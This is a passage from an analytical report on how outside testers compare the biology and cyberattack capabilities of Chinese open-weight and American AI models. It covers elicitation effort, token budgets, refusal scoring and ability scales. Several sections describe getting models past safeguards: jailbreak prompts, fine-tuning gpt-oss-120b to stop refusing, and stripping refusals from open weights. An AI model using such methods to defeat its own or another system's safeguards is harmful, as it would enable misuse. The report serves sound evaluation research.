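| SecureBio on GPT-5.5 (agent tests) | Shared scaffold and tools | The same, with GPT-5.5's filter off | GPT-5.5 gains on tasks that filters would block |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Recommended settings, shared scaffold and budget | The same scaffold and budget, filters off | Small |
| SaferAI on GLM-5.2 | Ordinary customer access, large budgets | The same budgets; refusals stopped one test | American models lose on tasks they refuse |
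| Agarwal on Kimi K3 | Plain questions, reasoning off | Plain questions, some blocked | Scores may be too low for both |
| OpenAI on gpt-oss-120b | Prompts to get past refusals, little or no browsing | Further training and browsing | Chinese models look too weak |

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b

The clearest case of unequal effort is in the last row of the table. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Because anyone can download and modify its weights, OpenAI first tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. It trained one version to stop refusing and to do better at biology, including with web browsing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

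OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models. It began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main comparison. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 came out during the work, so OpenAI added them.

The Chinese models received no further training. On a set of long-form questions about biological risk, they also lacked browsing, which gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's closed models had. OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get the Chinese models past their refusals. This provided some of the benefit of removing their safeguards, but not any skill that further training might have added.

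| Test | Trained gpt-oss-120b against the Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form risk questions | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Significantly better than all three |

SecureBio, an outside assessor, ran its own tests and found that the trained gpt-oss-120b generally did better than an untrained R1-0528. On SecureBio's four question-and-answer tests, gpt-oss-120b led R1-0528 with browsing by about 3 to 5 points. OpenAI acknowledged that the software used to give R1-0528 web access introduced some uncertainty, but doesn't say in which direction it affected the results. If the software worked badly, it lowered R1-0528's scores and made the lead look too large.

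A lead of 3 to 5 points is small when only one model had special training. If the same training had raised R1-0528's score by more than 5 points, R1-0528 would have come out ahead. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that, because they did not train the other models or give them the same tools, "we are underestimating their true worst-case capabilities".

The evaluators tried to estimate part of what was missing by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appeared to be built on DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. But such products are designed for ordinary research, so testing one is a poor substitute for training R1 for these tests.

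The paper's fairest comparison is between the released gpt-oss-120b without browsing and the Chinese models. On most tests, at least one of the other open-weight models scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b or better. On TroubleshootingBench, however, even gpt-oss-120b without the special training did significantly better than the Chinese models. Unequal training can't explain that lead, though access to browsing might.

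SecureBio finished its assessment before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, so it compared gpt-oss-120b only with the older R1-0528. In follow-up tests, OpenAI found that the two newer models were competitive with the trained gpt-oss-120b. SecureBio's ranking was therefore out of date by the time OpenAI published it.

OpenAI's two accounts of SecureBio's results also differ slightly. OpenAI states in the model card that the trained gpt-oss-120b remained below its closed o3 model in reliability and depth, while Wallace and colleagues report in their paper that the two models performed similarly on average. Both accounts can be right, because the paper's finding covers only the four question-and-answer tests, while the card's also covers agent tasks, long-form design tasks and manual testing.

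OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. The unequal effort makes this conclusion safer, because more effort on the Chinese models could only have raised what people could already do without gpt-oss-120b. But it also makes the same results weak evidence that gpt-oss-120b was better at biology than the Chinese models.

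### Token budgets in a cyberattack test

The best figures on how a larger token budget changes comparisons between Chinese and American models come from cybersecurity, not biology. SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 the same cyberattack tasks with budgets of 2 million and 50 million tokens.

| Token budget (cyberattack tasks) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 36.6% | 55.4% | 18.8 points |
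| 50 million | 76.2% | 88.1% | 11.9 points |

GPT-5.5 leads at both token budgets when the two models get the same one, but unequal budgets can put either model ahead. GLM-5.2 with 50 million tokens beats GPT-5.5 with 2 million by 21 points. If GPT-5.5 gets the 50 million and GLM-5.2 the 2 million, GLM-5.2 trails by 52 points. A reader who took each model's figure from a different report without checking the budgets could conclude that either model is more capable.

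GPT-5.5's lead shrinks by about 7 points as the budget grows, but this is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 benefits more from extra tokens. All four percentages are consistent with a set of 101 tasks, and with so few, a 7-point change could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 also had less room to improve. Its odds of solving a task were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's at the small budget and 2.3 times at the large one, so by that measure the lead hardly changed.

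Giving two models the same number of tokens also doesn't mean spending the same amount of money on them. If GLM-5.2's score rises by the same amount each time the budget doubles, it would need about 9 million tokens to match what GPT-5.5 did with 2 million. It would then reach that score for less money if its tokens cost less than about a fifth as much as GPT-5.5's. Someone with a fixed amount of money would care more about how the models compare at equal spending than at equal tokens.

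Budgets can be hard to compare even when testers publish them. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens for two of its agent tests, which covered cybersecurity and moving software between programming languages. Tokens the model writes count in full, new tokens it reads count at 23%, and all tokens it takes in, including repeats, count at another 2%. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 400,000 new ones, but takes in 10 million altogether because it rereads the earlier text at every step. That is 10.1 million tokens by a plain count, but only 392,000 weighted tokens. CAISI's limit of 1 million may therefore allow more work than a plain limit of 2 million.

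A scaffold designed for the task can also raise a score. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) describes a system in which several specialised agents find software flaws, build exploits and check each other's work. Using GLM-5.2, the system solved 1,278 of 1,507 tasks, or 84.8%, on the first attempt. It scored 84.0% with the older GLM-5.1, a difference small enough to be chance. Tencent used different tasks from SaferAI, so comparing the two results can't show how much Tencent's scaffold added.

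### Whether biology scores respond in the same way

Budgets may matter less for many biology tests than for cyberattack tasks, where the agent can usually check whether it has succeeded. For example, it can see whether a program has crashed and keep trying until something works. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. More attempts help only if the model can recognise success. When asked why a virus culture failed, the model can't check its answer this way, so it may produce ten explanations and be unable to identify the right one.

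Wallace and colleagues found some support for this in biology. On the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, they took a vote among several independent answers to each question. Adding more answers did not improve the score, as one would expect if the model lacked the practical knowledge the questions required.

That result covers only one way to use a larger budget. Longer reasoning within a single answer can still help. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b scored 13 points higher at high reasoning effort than at low, enough to reverse many of the rankings in outside tests. But GPQA Diamond covers physics and chemistry as well as biology, and the gain may have come mainly from questions that require calculation.

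Agent tests in biology are more like the cyberattack tasks. A model that designs DNA fragments can check them against a supplier's rules, and one that writes code for a laboratory robot can run it in a simulator. SecureBio noticed that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology in such tests but sometimes made simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. An agent with more turns could find and correct such errors. With few turns, a model would lose points for careless use of tools as well as for a lack of biological skill.

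The cyberattack results are therefore not a sound basis for adjusting a VCT score, which comes from single questions. They are more relevant to agent tests in biology, where two testers with different budgets could report very different scores for GLM-5.2. To measure the effect, a tester would have to run the same biology tasks on a Chinese and an American model at several budgets. If the scores stopped rising before the largest budget, the budget would not explain any remaining gap.

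### Changes that only open weights allow

Outside testers of Chinese models have one advantage over those testing American models, which is that they can remove the refusals from downloaded weights or train the model further without asking anyone. Outside testers of GPT-6.2 Astra can't do either, and even SecureBio gets a version without safeguards only if the developer agrees.

The gap in effort is partly a choice, because CAISI could have removed GLM-5.2's trained refusals. Testing the model as released was still reasonable for comparing models under similar conditions.

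A wrongdoer doesn't have equal access to open-weight and closed models, so equal effort is the wrong aim for someone concerned about misuse. The railfree variant of GPT-6.2 Astra shows what the model could do if every biological safeguard failed, but OpenAI has not released it. A member of the public could have a modified GLM-5.2. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what an attacker might get from a closed model through jailbreaks.

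On this view, most outside tests underestimate open-weight Chinese models because testers stop well short of what a capable attacker could get the models to do. An estimate can also become too low after publication. Tencent published its result just a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Customers can build scaffolds around closed models too, but the public can also keep training an open-weight model to improve it.

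The gpt-oss tests suggest that further training has limits. Even with OpenAI's own training methods, gpt-oss-120b stayed below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols and did not reach the High level in OpenAI's risk policy. On one of the tests where training helped most, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, so much of the gain came from removing refusals. A Chinese model that already answers nearly everything would gain less from removing them.

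Cost also limits what outsiders can do. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 61 gigabytes and fit on a single specialised chip. Kimi K3's are more than 20 times as large, so training it further would require far more hardware. An outside tester with a small budget might modify such a model badly and get a score well below what a better-funded attacker could achieve.

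## Common scales and estimates of the gap in months

Testers can sometimes compare two models that were given different tests by placing both on one scale of ability. CAISI and SecureBio publish scales of this kind, and several estimates of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones are based on one.

### Ability and difficulty

CAISI builds its scale with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question together. Here the models are the students. If a model has ability *θ* and a question has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of answering correctly is

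*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>*δ* − *θ*</sup>)

A model whose ability (*θ*) equals a question's difficulty (*δ*) has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model's odds of success, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, are e<sup>*θ* − *δ*</sup>, so a given gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every question. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point gain multiplies the odds by ten. A model 400 points stronger than another therefore has a 91% chance on a question where the weaker model has 50%, and a 53% chance where the weaker model has 10%.

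In the invented example below, a Chinese and an American model share only the middle set of questions.

| | Easy set | Middle set | Hard set | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | 80% | 50% | Not taken | 65% |
| American model | Not taken | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |

The plain averages put the Chinese model ahead because it took the easier questions. On the middle set, the Chinese model's odds of success are 1 to 1 and the American model's are 3 to 1. This threefold difference in odds makes the American model 191 points stronger. The other results show how hard the remaining sets are, so the formula can estimate the missing scores. The American model would get 92% of the easy set right (odds of 12 to 1), and the Chinese model would get 25% of the hard set right (1 to 3). Over all three sets, the American model would score 72% and the Chinese model 52%.

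This ranking depends entirely on the shared questions. With 100 of them, the 191-point gap has a 95% range of about 87 to 295 points. With 20, the range is −42 to 424, so the Chinese model might be the stronger one. Two models that share no questions can be linked through a third model that was tested on both sets, but the chance errors in the third model's results add to theirs. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models and 15 tests, including older ones such as Humanity's Last Exam.

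CAISI also uses the formula to fill gaps in its own results. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on a set of cybersecurity challenges is partly a prediction, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

### SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio's dashboard includes the Bio Capabilities Index, a scale for biology alone. SecureBio calculates it with the same method Epoch AI uses for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general ability. The method uses each model's total score on each test, not its results on individual questions, to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty.

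The index's advantage is that one tester produced all the scores with one procedure. But in its announcement, SecureBio doesn't explain which tests enter the index, how much weight each has or whether refused questions count as wrong. Some of SecureBio's tests are private, so outsiders can't recalculate the index. They also can't safely add a figure from a US system card, since OpenAI counts refusals as failures on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and SecureBio usually leaves them out.

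Text-only models are also hard to compare. If SecureBio entered GLM-5.2's result on the 101 text questions as an ordinary VCT score, the index would treat those questions and the full set of 322 as equally hard.

### What the scales assume

CAISI put Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. Its formula gives each model a single ability, so that gap implies that Opus has about three times DeepSeek's odds of answering any question correctly. The test results don't fit that pattern. Opus led clearly in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, and on one of the two software tests, but DeepSeek scored slightly higher on the science test FrontierScience and on all three mathematics tests. The 199-point lead is an average over five subjects, and it would change if CAISI had not weighted them equally.

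Biology may not be a single ability either. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra on two of its subject tests and worse on two others, so an index that combined the four might show little difference between the two models.

The formula also doesn't account for guessing. If a question is far too hard for a model, the predicted chance of success is close to zero, but on a four-option test such as GPQA Diamond, a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

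For comparisons in biology, the most troublesome assumption is that a wrong answer reflects a lack of ability. Suppose a model would score 80% on a test, but a filter blocks half of the questions and the tester marks those as wrong. The score falls to 40%, and the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of six, from 4:1 to 2:3. That lowers the model's rating by 311 points on CAISI's scale. On the same scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5 and 460 points below GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out about eight months after GPT-5, so the best American models were gaining about 58 points a month. At that pace, the filter would make the model look over five months further behind than it is.

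CAISI avoided most of this error by switching off the American models' filters. But it scores each response as correct or incorrect, so a refusal that comes from a model's training presumably still counts as incorrect.

A better approach is to leave blocked questions blank, like the sets that the models didn't take in the example above. The method then allows for the difficulty of the missing questions, which a refusal-corrected score doesn't. In the earlier hypothetical test of 60 routine and 40 sensitive questions, the American model refused all the sensitive ones. Its refusal-corrected score was 85%, but it would have scored 75% if it had answered everything. Its odds of answering a routine question correctly were 1.42 times the Chinese model's. The Chinese model got half of the sensitive questions right, so applying the same ratio gives the American model an estimated 59% on those questions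 and 74% on the whole test, very close to the true 75%.

That estimate works because the American model's lead is about the same on both kinds of question. It would fail if the developer had removed dangerous biology from the training data, as *BioTIER* recommends for the most hazardous material. The model could then do well on routine questions but poorly on the ones it refused.

### The ability scale in the Kimi K3 audit

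Agarwal fitted a similar scale to the three comparison models in his audit of Kimi K3. On biology, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out close together and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last. K3 isn't on the scale because Agarwal published no question-by-question results for it.

A filter blocked 757 of Sonnet's 1,273 biology questions, and Agarwal doesn't explain how he entered them in the fit. He very probably counted them as wrong. The fit covers all 1,273 questions, and Sonnet's overall score of 26.4%, from the same logs, includes the blocked ones as wrong answers.

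Treating the blocked questions as missing instead of wrong would shrink the gap between GPT-4o and Sonnet, though it might not change their order. When blocked questions count as wrong, GPT-4o's odds of a right answer are about 16 times Sonnet's, or 480 points on CAISI's scale. Sonnet scored 65.1% on the questions that weren't blocked. If GPT-4o scored its usual 85% on those same questions, its odds would be only three times Sonnet's, or 193 points. On these rough figures, the filter accounts for about 60% of the apparent gap. The rest of the gap is also doubtful, because 65.1% is a poor estimate of what Sonnet knows.

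Counting Sonnet's blocked answers as mistakes also distorts the difficulty estimates. With only three models, a question that GPT-4o and DeepSeek both got right but Sonnet was blocked on looks harder than it is. Agarwal warns that the panel is too small for precise claims. Sonnet also came last on a cybersecurity test, for which he gives no count of blocked questions. Since Sonnet's logs for both tests are public, anyone could refit the scale with the blocked questions left blank.

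### How many months behind

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures the gap in months from the date when a closed model first reached an open model's score to the open model's release. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The choice of tests alone could explain why one estimate is nearly twice the other.

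Other estimates cover different models and subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several from 2025 and 2026, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on cyberattack skills.

| Source | Models | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 |
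| SecureBio | Open-weight models | Not stated | About 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Cyberattacks and biology | 2 to 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyberattacks | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 |

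None of these estimates measures dangerous biology on its own. SecureBio's four-month figure appears in a summary of its biological safeguard test, but it probably comes from Epoch AI's general estimate, since the full paper, *BioTIER*, cites that estimate when it discusses the lag. Epoch AI's estimate also covers open-weight models from any country, not just China.

SaferAI's range is the only one in the table described as covering biology. At least some of its biology tasks, those from LAB-Bench, test ordinary research skills. SaferAI compared GLM-5.2, which came out in June, with GPT-5.5, which came out in April. If the range refers to release dates, its lower end means the two models were about equal.

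Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag and CAISI's estimate of eight months may describe a similar difference in ability. Epoch AI reports that its four-month lag corresponds to 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, even though those two models came out eight months apart. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, and the strongest model in its comparison was GPT-5.5.

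The two figures can differ because there are several ways to measure a gap in months. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, but by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60 on the same index, 9 points higher. The time since a closed model first reached the open model's level can be short even when the best closed model is far ahead. The post *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* describes Epoch AI's four-month estimate as based on a "generous definition of catching up".

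The number of months also depends on how fast American models improve. At 58 points a month, a 460-point gap is eight months. If the pace doubled, the same 460-point gap would be four months.

### CAISI's choice of tests

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American models, not eight. Much of the difference comes from tests that DeepSeek didn't report, including ARC-AGI-2 (an abstract reasoning test), the cybersecurity challenges and PortBench (CAISI's private software test). A critic could object that CAISI, a US government body, chose tests on which a Chinese model would do badly.

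CAISI replies that it fixed the set in advance and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". That rules out dropping tests after seeing DeepSeek's scores. The set could still have favoured American models from the start, since a tester may know from earlier evaluations where Chinese models tend to be weak.

Private tests are worth including because developers are much less likely to have trained on them. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured it at 41.7% on PortBench, well below the 60% that the older Opus 4.6 scored. However, outsiders cannot check whether the questions in private tests are fair.

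The choice of tests affects the estimated gap far more than chance does. The 95% range for DeepSeek's score is plus or minus 28 points, or about half a month at 58 points a month. The estimates from DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's tests differ by six months.

CAISI's set of tests also changed between its two reports. The July report on GLM-5.2 doesn't list ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and it adds a test of writing software exploits. The drop in the estimated gap from eight months to six is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers caught up by two months.

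The main problem for biology is that the set contains no test of hazardous knowledge. Biology appears only in general science tests, and CAISI ran only the olympiad questions from FrontierScience, not its research problems. The natural sciences had a fifth of the weight in the DeepSeek evaluation, so if a third of the science questions were about biology, it would make up about 7% of the overall scale.

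A reader therefore can't infer the gap in dangerous biology capabilities from the eight-month figure. SecureBio could estimate that gap by applying the *D* − *T* rule to its Bio Capabilities Index, as long as it treated refusals and image questions the same way for every model.

### What AEF-1 would and wouldn't fix

Many of the problems with these comparisons come from missing information that a reporting standard could require. AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist on matters such as control by the developer and conflicts of interest. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about testers who work inside AI companies, calls for transparency about methods, findings, access and the terms of the evaluation.

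If an outside tester followed these rules and described every setting, some problems would disappear and others would only become easier to see.

| Problem | With full reporting |
|---|---|
| Unknown model version, filter or route of access | Mostly solved |
| Pressure from the tested developer | Reduced |
| Different rules for counting refusals | Solved if the tester publishes the counts |
| Unequal effort to draw out ability | Visible but not corrected |
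| Different questions, formats or graders | Visible but not corrected |
| Private tests that outsiders can't run | Unchanged |

SecureBio reviewed its own assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against the AEF-1 standard, described its methods and named the safeguard settings of each variant. So readers can see that the 61% score on VCT excludes refused questions and comes from a variant with the classifiers off. Comparing that score with a Chinese model's would still require running the same test on the Chinese model under similar conditions.

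AEF-1 also covers only outside evaluations, while a system card mostly contains a developer's tests of its own model. The proposed STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests is more useful for system cards because it is addressed to developers.

The rules on independence have gaps as well. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1 bars the developer of the tested system, but not its competitors, from financially controlling the tester. The rule would therefore allow an American company to control an organisation that tests Chinese models, although the tester would have to disclose any equity stake the company held. The checklist also covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left or are discussing a job. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison,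 asks about interests from the previous 48 months.

Several AI firms helped pay for the development of *BioTIER*, a biology test that ranks American and Chinese models together, which raises the question of whether funding from competitors influenced it. The paper states that funders had no role in the prompts, the methods or the writing, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. Readers could judge for themselves if the paper named the firms.

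Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with a tester's hope of being invited back. This concern applies mainly to American models, since someone who downloads GLM-5.2 doesn't depend on Z.ai for future access.

Even a strict standard can't require testers to publish everything. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in guidance summarised by UK AISI, recommends that testers state their aims and methods clearly but withhold sensitive chemical and biological data. SecureBio redacts hazardous material and protected intellectual property, doesn't let developers redact unfavourable findings, and reports whether a redaction affects its conclusions. Testers who follow such rules can still publish question-by-question results, which would let readers fit their own ability scale and see how much the ranking changes when refused questions are left blank.
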